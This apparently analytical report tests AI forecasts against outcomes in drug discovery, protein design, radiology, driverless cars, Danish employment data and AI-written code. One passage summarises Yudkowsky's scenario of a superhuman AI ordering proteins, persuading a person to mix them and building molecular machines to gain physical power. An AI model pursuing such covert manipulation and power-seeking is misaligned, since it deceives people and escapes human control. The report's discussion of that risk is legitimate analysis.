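As of October 2026, US regulators had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Three candidates have advanced the furthest.

| Drug and developer | Disease | Contribution of AI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Nimbus, now Takeda) | Psoriasis | Helped choose among more than 13,000 compounds for a known target | FDA decision due by mid-March 2027 |
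| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs | Proposed both the target and the molecule | Phase III began in September 2026 |
| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody against a known target | Phase III, with results due in late 2028 or early 2029 |

Rentosertib is the best test of what AI can do by itself, because a lead investigator said that nobody had linked its target, a protein called TNIK, to fibrosis before. In a 12-week Phase II trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo. But each of the trial's four groups had about 18 people, too few to estimate the benefit reliably. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had given the drug to the first patient in what it called the world's first Phase III trial of a drug driven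 by generative AI. The trial will compare the drug with a placebo for a year in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres. The main results are expected in October 2029, according to the official registry.

Rentosertib also shows that AI saves time early in drug development. Insilico has said that it took about 18 months, starting in 2019, to get from a target to a molecule ready for preclinical testing, which typically takes several years. An investigator expects approval in late 2029 or 2030, three to four years after the start of Phase III, if everything goes well. The whole process would then have taken 10 or 11 years, somewhat less than usual, with most of that time spent on testing.

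Zasocitinib is much closer to approval. In its two main trials, 69 to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on placebo. Takeda also tested it against deucravacitinib, an approved pill that blocks the same protein, TYK2. Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, reports that 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib. The FDA is giving the application a priority review, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

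People disagree about whether zasocitinib is an AI drug. The trade press often treats it as one, for instance in BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*, and Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry* credits an "AI-driven design" to Nimbus and the software company Schrödinger. Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, which chemists had used for many years. Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, said that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound the company identified in 2020. The FDA won't settle the matter, because its approval records don't show whether developers used AI (IntuitionLabs, *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026*, 2026). If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March, it will depend on the definition of "AI-designed" whether a forecast of an AI-designed drug by 2027 has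 come true.

Researchers already knew that blocking TYK2 helps psoriasis, so zasocitinib's success shows that computers can help design a better molecule for a proven target, but it provides little evidence that AI can find new ways to treat disease. No one can credit the drug to AlphaFold2 either, which DeepMind released a year after Nimbus found the compound.

Several other candidates have failed. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that a Verge Genomics drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, did not get past an early trial. Recursion, one of the best-known AI drug companies, dropped programmes for an inherited tumour disorder and a gut infection, according to *When Innovation Becomes Narrative*. *Machine brains and their discontents* recounts that BenevolentAI laid off 180 employees after its clinical failures. But about 92% of all drugs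 that enter trials fail, so a list of failures cannot show that AI's candidates are worse than others without a count of successes as well.

### An early count of successes

Jayatunga and colleagues found in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in Phase I, well above the usual rate, and 4 of 10 in Phase II, which they considered about normal. They took the Phase I result as a sign that AI is good at designing molecules with drug-like properties. But Pearlman thinks the real obstacle "hasn't moved at all", because Phase I mainly tests whether people tolerate a drug and how the body handles it.

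Pearlman seems to go too far. If Phase I success rose to 85% and the other rates stayed the same, overall success would rise from 8% to 13%. More of the failures would come later, with Phase II failures rising from about 37 to 60 of every 100 drugs entering trials. This would strain the supply of patients and trial sites, but companies would still get about 60% more medicines from the same number of candidates.

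The Phase I advantage is less certain. Small companies with few products have strong reasons to continue with a drug after an ambiguous result, and some AI companies have chosen targets whose risks they already knew. Both would raise the success rate even if the molecules were no better.

The Phase II figure is even less certain. With 4 successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 12% to 74%, so AI drugs could be less than half as likely as others to pass Phase II or more than twice as likely. Researchers would need about 140 completed trials to distinguish a true rate of 40% from one of 29% with reasonable confidence. The count of 10 dates from the end of 2023 and needs an update, which could come years before enough drugs reach approval to compare.

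### A molecule that binds is not yet a drug

Bender and colleagues explain why AI could find far more *ligands*, molecules that bind to a target, without producing many more medicines. Public databases contain more than a million known ligands that have some biological effect, but only a few thousand drugs are on the market. Besides binding to its target, a drug has to reach the right tissue in a sufficient amount, avoid affecting other proteins, be safe and help the patient.

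They also explain why AI has advanced most in the early stages. A model learns well when it has plenty of relevant data, a clear goal and quick, reliable feedback. Protein structure prediction had all of these, and so does finding ligands, since a laboratory can measure binding in days. But only a trial in people can show conclusively whether a drug treats Alzheimer's disease, and more computing power cannot make the disease progress faster. Companies have therefore applied AI where data are plentiful, although they most need help in Phase II.

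One solution would be to find a laboratory measurement that predicts what will happen in patients. Shaywitz, who worked on such measurements at the drug company Merck, warns that proving they work is slow because researchers have to collect both the early measurement and the eventual outcome in many patients. Companies also have less incentive to pay for this work than for a new molecule, because they can patent the molecule, while the finished test may help their competitors.

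Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, puts the bottleneck even earlier. She divides the work into finding the mechanism behind a disease, making a drug that acts on it, and getting the drug to the right patients. AI has helped most with the second step. Koller thinks the industry is getting good at making drugs that act on a chosen mechanism, but that it often chooses the wrong one.

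The crowding of drug pipelines supports her. In 2024, 37 targets, each with more than 50 drugs aimed at it, accounted for about a quarter of all drug-target pairings. The total pipeline had nearly doubled in a decade, but far fewer new targets were entering it each year. The venture capitalist Bruce Booth, whom Pearlman quotes, counts more than 100 programmes against each of the eight most popular targets. He expects AI to make the crowding worse for the next three to five years, because models work best on familiar biology. Patients may still benefit if the best drug wins, but much of the investment will be wasted.

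However, a drug can fail in Phase II even when its target is right. The dose may be too low, too little of the drug may reach the tissue, or the trial may enrol the wrong patients. Better design could prevent some of these failures. Shaywitz mentions this objection, but nobody seems to know what share of failures has these causes. A better ligand would help more if that share is large.

### Are AI's medicines overdue?

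Supporters of AI reply that it is too early to judge. *Is machine learning taking over drug discovery?* sets out the argument that if the technology works but its products are still in the pipeline, an influx of new drugs should follow once the first wave gets through. Santoro (2026) calls 2026 the first year in which a meaningful group of AI-designed drugs reaches Phase III. Most drugs now in late trials began with methods from 2019 or 2020, so they provide little evidence of what current AI can do.

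This reply works for forecasts that AI would lead to *more* medicines, because a project that began in 2021 would not normally be finished yet. It works less well for forecasts that AI would deliver medicines *faster*, because under those forecasts the normal schedule would no longer apply. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) cites Bender and colleagues' observation that many of AI's proponents had claimed a meaningful reduction in timelines. Rentosertib took about seven years to reach Phase III, which is a modest gain.

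Alphabet created Isomorphic Labs to apply AlphaFold to medicine. Its founder, Demis Hassabis, hopes for a process that generates "dozens of drugs each year". The FDA now approves about 50 a year from the entire industry. As of January 2026, Isomorphic had not started a clinical trial. Hassabis gave no deadline, so his hope can't count as a failed forecast, and a company that began work in 2021 could start its first trials in 2026 or 2027 and still be on a normal schedule.

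Past experience gives some reason to doubt that AI will raise the number of new medicines per dollar. Genetically engineered proteins, genomics and robotic testing of huge numbers of compounds were each a real advance at one stage of drug development, but Shaywitz notes that the industry adopted them without an obvious rise in its overall productivity.

Investors disagree about what would bring that about. Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners believes AI will fundamentally disrupt the industry once there is regulatory reform and more data on cells and populations. Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital expects AI to help mostly with statistics and paperwork, because the largest costs come from recruiting and monitoring patients at hundreds of sites. Both could be right at different times, as the bottleneck moves from biology to running trials.

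### Protein folding and molecular machines

Some people expected protein science to produce much more than medicines. In *Molecular engineering* (1981), Eric Drexler, then a researcher at MIT, argued that the ability to design proteins would open a path to building devices atom by atom. Living cells already contain protein machines, such as the ribosome, which assembles new proteins by following instructions in RNA. Drexler proposed that engineers could design similar machines, use them to position reactive molecules precisely, and so build better machines from other materials.

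Eliezer Yudkowsky described a much faster version in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). In his scenario, a superhuman AI solves the protein folding problem, orders custom-made proteins from commercial laboratories and persuades someone to mix them. The proteins form a crude molecular machine that can follow instructions, and the AI uses it to build more advanced machines. He imagined this might take about a week after the AI solved the folding problem.

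AlphaFold2 has been around for six years without anything of the kind, but it is not a plain case of a milestone without its consequence, because it did not meet the condition that either writer set. Drexler's condition was the ability to *design* proteins. He explicitly separated this from predicting how natural proteins fold, and thought design might be easier, since engineers could choose sequences whose shapes were easy to foresee. Yudkowsky wrote of cracking the folding problem "to the extent of" being able to create proteins that perform specific functions in a complex chemical system. Designers work in the opposite direction from AlphaFold2, starting with a function and looking for a shape and a sequence that will perform it.

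Yudkowsky's scenario also depends on an AI far more capable than people, which could plan every later step by itself. He offered it to illustrate how quickly such an AI might gain power over the physical world, not to predict what human biologists would do with a folding program, so AlphaFold2 doesn't test it.

Protein design comes closer to both conditions, and it has improved quickly. In 2003 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington created a protein with a shape unknown in nature, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design. The field has already produced a medicine, the Covid-19 vaccine SKYCovione, which South Korea approved in 2022. The vaccine is built on a protein particle that researchers at Baker's university designed by computer.

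Much recent work aims to design *binders*, proteins that attach to a chosen target. As late as 2022, researchers typically tested tens of thousands of designs for each target to find a few that worked. Watson and colleagues (2023) reported that 19% of the designs they tested from RFdiffusion, a specialised AI model, bound to their targets. Pacesa and colleagues (2025) reported an average of 46% for BindCraft, a method that uses AlphaFold2 to shape the designs.

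On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. Its general-purpose models had designed proteins by reasoning and writing code, and laboratory tests found signs of binding for all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a *Nature* report. This is lower than the rates for specialised models, but the targets and tests differed, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. OpenAI also used specialised models to help supply sequences and select candidates. The result is interesting mainly because GPT-6 wasn't built for biology.

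An 11% success rate would be more than enough for some purposes. If a machine needs five designed parts and engineers can test only the finished machine, all five parts will work in about one attempt in 62,000. If they can test each part separately, they need about nine designs per part, or 45 in total. The success rate matters less than whether the parts work together and whether anyone can find the faulty one when they don't.

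Binding is also the easiest function to design, and it is an early step towards a molecular machine, much as finding a ligand is an early step towards a drug. A molecular machine also has to move in a controlled way, use energy and repeat a sequence of actions. In 2022, Baker's group designed protein axles and rotors that fitted together. The rotors could sit in several positions around the axle, but no fuel drove them in one direction. Nobody has reported a designed protein system that builds other devices from instructions, as the ribosome does.

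Drexler's condition is therefore partly met, Yudkowsky's is not, and no one has yet built the molecular factories that both described. Drexler set no deadline, so his forecast has not failed. Better binding rates are weak evidence about whether it will come true. A designed machine that used fuel to carry out even a short series of programmed chemical steps would be much stronger evidence.

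## Employment data: radiologists and drivers

Forecasters often assume that once a machine can do the central task of an occupation, employers will need far fewer people in it. Radiologists (doctors who interpret medical images) and drivers are good test cases for this assumption because well-known people made public predictions about both, often with dates.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

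In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten (Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*), which put the later deadline in 2026.

Gans, an economist who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton predicted a milestone, that machines would read images better than people. His advice depended on the further assumption that hospitals would then need few new radiologists.

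AI reached Hinton's milestone early on some narrow tasks, but it has not reached it for radiology as a whole. The CheXNet model, released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. In a Swedish study from 2023, AI alone was as good as the usual pair of radiologists at reading screening mammograms, the X-rays that check for breast cancer (AuntMinnie). The American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products that US regulators have cleared. But Mousa notes that most models do one task on one type of scan, and that about 60% are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer.

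Demand for radiologists rose anyway. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active American radiologists has grown by about 10% in ten years. In May 2026, 7,469 job postings were open, 1,470 of them for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Mousa cites a different survey that puts pay at $520,000 in 2025, up 48% since 2015. Consumer prices rose by about 36% over that decade, so pay rose by less than 10% after inflation.

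The growth in numbers is also modest, given that the US population over 65, which needs the most scans, grew by roughly a quarter in the same period. These totals can't show how many radiologists hospitals would have hired without AI, but they show that Hinton's advice was bad. Training often takes five or six years, so if hospitals had stopped taking trainees in 2016, the supply of new radiologists would have ended by about 2022. American programmes offered 1,208 places in 2025. Even at a thousand new radiologists a year, the country would now have at least 4,000 fewer during a shortage.

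### The MASAI trial

The best evidence of how AI affects radiologists' workload comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to screening with AI support, which worked as follows:

1. The software gave each mammogram a risk score.
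2. One radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms, and two read the higher-risk ones.
3. The software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to check.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson, Sartor and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, January 2026) reported the final results, which concern *interval cancers*, those diagnosed after a screening that seemed clear and before the next one is due.

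| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

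Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, without significantly more false alarms. The reduction in readings was close to the maximum the design allowed. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the number of readings could not have fallen by much more than half.

The result for interval cancers is less certain. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, which they did. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases", but that difference may be due to chance.

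Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 338 / (338 + 82) for the AI group. The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because any extra detection increases it, even of a tumour that would never have harmed the woman. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused symptoms.

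Results from everyday screening are similar. In Denmark, radiologists' workload fell by about a third after AI was introduced, and detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Many Swedish regions have started using AI too. American hospitals would save less by copying MASAI, because they usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram, which leaves no second reading to drop.

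### Why hospitals still need radiologists

People have offered four main explanations, and researchers have measured some of them much better than others.

First, reading scans is only part of the job. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, which Mousa cites, radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest overseeing scans, talking to other doctors, teaching and doing similar work. If AI cut reading time by 44%, such a radiologist would save about 16% of the working day. Caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, which would more than use up the saving.

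But the 36% figure is old and doesn't fit every radiologist. Jeff Chang, who later founded an AI company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he used to read 150 to 200 imaging studies in a night shift. The share of radiologists who do no interventional work, such as procedures guided by scans, rose from a third in 2008 to half in 2023 (Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026)). AI could replace more of the work in those jobs.

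An AI model's accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital other than the one where it was trained. Hospitals use different equipment and record data differently, and training sets tend to leave out blurred or ambiguous images. Of the models cleared in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested at only one hospital.

In the 1990s, trials suggested that an earlier generation of software, called computer-aided detection, helped radiologists find more breast cancers. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying an extra $7 per mammogram for its use, and by 2010 it was part of about 74% of mammograms. But when researchers analysed 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, they found that the clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018. MASAI is more convincing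 than the early trials because it tested AI on ordinary patients in a working screening programme.

The third explanation is liability and payment. Medicare pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, as does Medicaid, the public insurer for people on low incomes. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes by itself. These rules are well documented, but nobody has measured how many jobs they protect. MedScout's market data suggest that payment determines which imaging tools spread widely (Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026)), and the history of the $7 fee supports that.

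Finally, doctors may order more scans when reading them gets cheaper. This happened when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. Across the United States, imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and Mousa reports no layoffs. No one has shown that AI has had the same effect. The recent growth in caseloads could come entirely from an ageing population and wider insurance coverage.

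A simpler reason may be that many radiologists hardly use AI. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that only 48% used it at all. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, also says detection tools can slow radiologists down because they have to check every finding (Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026)).

In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and now expects radiologists and AI to interpret most images together (AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*). The narrower claim holds up fairly well, but it doesn't justify telling people to stop training radiologists. Demand for radiologists has not fallen so far, and both of his deadlines have passed.

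### Driverless cars

In December 2016, White House economists estimated that automated vehicles could threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million American jobs. They gave no date, but companies were promising the vehicles within a few years.

Engineers had passed an early milestone in November 2007, at the Urban Challenge held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Eleven driverless vehicles set out on a 60-mile course through a mock town on a disused air base in California. They had to obey traffic rules and share the road with each other and with human drivers. Six finished, and the winner, from Carnegie Mellon University, averaged about 14 miles an hour. The course had no pedestrians or traffic lights, so it was a poor test of driving in a real city.

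| Forecast | Date due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson of Google (2015): his son, then 11, won't need a driving licence | About 2019 | Google's successor company, Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020 |
| Ford (2016): a large ride service using cars with no steering wheel | 2021 | Ford's self-driving venture, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
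| John Zimmer of Lyft (2016): most Lyft rides will be in self-driving cars | 2021 | People still drove nearly all of them |
| Elon Musk of Tesla (2019): more than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | Tesla began a small service in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat |

Rare events caused much of the delay. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her, partly because its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Rare events still cause problems. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road while they waited for remote staff to confirm what to do.

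Proving that a car is safe also takes a great deal of driving. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked this out in 2016. Americans then died in crashes at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet had the same death rate *r*, its chance of covering *n* miles without a death would be about e^(−rn). For that chance to be as low as 5%, *n* must be

3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

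A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and a software update could make some of the evidence out of date.

Other steps were slow or expensive. Waymo maps each area in detail before it carries passengers there. California did not let companies charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours until August 2023. Two months later, the state suspended the permit of Cruise, Waymo's main rival, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. General Motors had put more than $10 billion into Cruise when it stopped funding the robotaxis in 2024. Each laser sensor of the kind mounted on the roofs of early self-driving cars cost about $75,000.

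Waymo's paid rides have since grown from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025 and more than 400,000 in February 2026. By then it served the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami areas. In China, Baidu's driverless service reached 250,000 rides a week in October 2025.

Waymo reported that its driverless cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, based on 127 million miles up to September 2025. The comparison is the company's own, but a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found a similar fall in injury claims. The distance is too short to say much about deaths, because human drivers would have had only one or two fatal crashes over it at the average American rate.

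None of this has visibly reduced the number of drivers. The United States had about 1.7 million heavy-truck drivers in 2015 and about 2.1 million in 2024, according to official payroll figures. Driverless trucks began commercial trips in Texas only in 2025, so they could hardly have affected the 2024 total. Taxi employment is harder to track because the payroll figures exclude the self-employed, who include most ride-hailing drivers. Uber had about 3.9 million drivers and couriers worldwide at the end of 2018 and more than 8 million in 2025. Traditional taxi drivers did suffer from competition with other human drivers who found passengers through an app.

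Driverless taxis arrived late and their use is still growing, so their effect on jobs has barely had time to appear. Waymo provides 400,000 rides a week, while Uber handles more than 250 million trips and deliveries. If drivers' jobs disappear, the first signs should come from the few cities where Waymo operates, and they would not be visible in national totals for years.

### Evidence from the Danish workforce

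Radiologists and drivers may not be typical, because they became famous examples partly due to the striking forecasts about them. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) studied AI chatbots in 11 occupations that seemed especially exposed to them, including software developers, accountants, journalists, teachers and office clerks. In late 2024 they invited 115,000 Danish workers to a survey, and about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces completed it. They linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

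The two economists then compared how the pay of chatbot users and non-users had changed since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022:

effect = (change in users' pay) − (change in non-users' pay)

The study compared workers in the same occupation and adjusted for age, gender and experience. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged their use earned about 9% more than similar non-users, but the whole gap dated from before ChatGPT, which is why it matters to look at changes in earnings rather than levels.

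On average, chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours, and the results rule out an effect larger than 2%. The 2025 version of the study ruled out an effect larger than 1% (FlowingData, 2025). The result was the same for people who used chatbots daily and for those who said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks at work.

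A limit of 2% is small compared with forecasts of mass unemployment, but it does not rule out modest gains. If chatbots saved workers 3% of their time and employers passed on a third of the value in pay, earnings would rise by 1%, which is too small for the study to detect. Like the AlphaFold comparisons, the study would also largely miss an effect that was the same for users and non-users, though almost all non-users said that chatbots had not affected their pay.

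Humlum and Vestergaard also looked at young workers, whose share of jobs in the exposed occupations had fallen by about 0.6 percentage points. The fall was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Given the margin of error, those workplaces could account for at most 0.14 points, or roughly a quarter of the decline.

A newer Danish study, *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), does find an effect on jobs. It identified firms that first used AI in 2023 and projected each firm's employment from its growth in 2021 and 2022. Relative to similar firms without AI, employment at the adopters was about 6% below its projected level after two years and 11% below by late 2025. The whole effect came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent workers. They hired fewer people but did not lay off more, and wages did not change. In the occupations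 most exposed to AI, employment at adopting firms fell about 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations.

The extra year of data explains only part of the disagreement, because a gap had already opened after two years. The studies also define adoption differently, one by workers' reports that their employer encouraged chatbots and the other by firms' reports of using any AI. Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, since a firm may adopt AI as part of a wider plan to stay small. Their method also depends on two unusual years. Firms that grew fast as the pandemic eased would probably have slowed anyway, which would exaggerate the effect if many of them were adopters.

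American evidence is mixed too. In the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 6% from late 2022 to mid-2025, while employment of older workers grew. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025), which summarises that result, found higher earnings in exposed occupations and little or no effect on unemployment.

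Signe Krogstrup, a governor of Denmark's central bank, said that "the transformation we expected from AI has begun in Denmark" (Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026)). But the bank found no clear effect on total employment, and Krogstrup thinks that the people AI-adopting firms would have hired found work elsewhere. That may get harder as more firms adopt AI. The share of surveyed Danish firms using it rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, and if the newer adopters also hire less, national figures should begin to show the effect within a few years. In 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, so his forecast is not fully due until 2030.

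## Trials and company records: AI that writes most of the code

The deadlines for another of Amodei's forecasts have also passed. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing "essentially all of the code" within twelve. He said programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and how to design it. He expected people to become more productive as long as that work remained, but thought AI would eventually take it over too.

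AI companies hope that once AI reaches the milestone of writing 90% of code, programmers will produce more software. The companies also hope to improve their own models faster, because much of AI research consists of writing and running code.

### The dispute over the 90% forecast

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant everyone's, he was clearly wrong. In February 2026, five months after the later deadline, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code wrote only about 4% of the changes that programmers saved to GitHub, the largest site for storing code, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. Other AI tools wrote some of the rest, but probably far less than the further 86% that his forecast required.

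In October 2025 the AI safety organisation Redwood Research treated the forecast more charitably, as a claim about Anthropic's own code, in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Amodei had said in September that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of it. He complained that people thought his forecast had failed because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers, a consequence he had never predicted. Weeks later he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held on many teams but "not uniformly".

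Redwood Research thought the forecast had probably failed. Based partly on conversations with Anthropic employees, it estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines that Anthropic's engineers *merged*, meaning added to the shared codebase that the company's products run on. On a minority of teams, the share was about 90%. The company-wide share was probably closer to 90% if it included all code that was at all useful, such as scripts that someone runs once and deletes.

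Both figures can be right. Suppose that in one week engineers merge 500 lines they wrote by hand and 500 lines written by AI, and AI also writes 4,000 lines of throwaway scripts. AI has then written half of the merged code but 90% of all the code. A company could also count accepted edits, meaning AI suggestions that a programmer keeps. That would give a third figure, because programmers may rewrite a suggestion before they merge it.

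Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged, up from the low single digits before Claude Code's release in February 2025. The company's leaders put the share at 90% or more, but their figure included scripts and experimental code.

The true share of merged lines was probably above 80% as well. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. If Claude had written exactly 80% of them, the remaining fifth would be 1.6 times an engineer's entire 2024 output, which is hard to believe when engineers now mostly direct and review. Anthropic acknowledges that its tracking misses some of Claude's work and that the remainder includes code that other programs generate automatically.

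At Anthropic, the milestone therefore came roughly on time by the loosest count and at least several months late by the count most programmers would use. Redwood Research also doubted that it mattered much, guessing that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of low-value code. One reader, who would have expected at least a fourfold gain, objected that engineers are still responsible for the quality of what they merge.

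### Trials with individual programmers

METR had already tried to measure the gain directly in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

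The trial is still widely quoted, but it tested tools from early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
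| New developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the newer results is clearly different from zero, but METR thinks both are too low. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30 to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason.

Such choices can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI would cut three of them to one hour each and make no difference to the other seven, saving 27% of the total time. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the trial will measure no saving.

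Other problems made the results harder to interpret. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Developers who ran several AI agents at once couldn't easily say how long each task had taken, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the group without AI. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much. It is now considering shorter experiments, fixed tasks and better surveys.

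Surveys avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI, but they depend on people's own estimates. In a survey published in May by METR (2026), the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. People may be spending some of the saved time on things that weren't worth doing before. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when participants in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, but the conflict is a reason to treat the higher figures with caution.

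### From code to finished software

Even if AI makes programmers faster, the gain seems to shrink at several points between writing code and releasing it to users. One is human review, which Anthropic has found to be a new bottleneck now that its engineers merge so much code. An automated reviewer also reads every change, and the company estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. That is useful, but people still have to check for the rest.

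Some of the extra code is also worth less. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic cites the fixes as an example of work that wouldn't otherwise have been done, so they didn't save it four years of salary. Developers in METR's second trial also said they wrote different amounts of documentation and tests when they could use AI.

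Choosing what to build takes time too. Anthropic's staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Once a program is built, customers still have to find it and decide they want it, and AI coding does not speed that up.

Even so, the volume of code keeps growing. Programmers saved about a billion changes to GitHub in 2025, and by mid-2026 they were saving 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. These counts don't measure how much of the new code ended up in finished software.

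### From eight times the code to faster research

The larger prediction is that automated coding will speed up AI research itself. Research includes a lot of work besides coding, such as choosing questions and interpreting results, so eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what it might mean. Kwa (2026) assumed that Anthropic's researchers used to spend half their time coding, that they divide their time sensibly, and that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If code and other work combine by multiplication (σ = 1), then

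increase in a researcher's output = √8 ≈ 2.8

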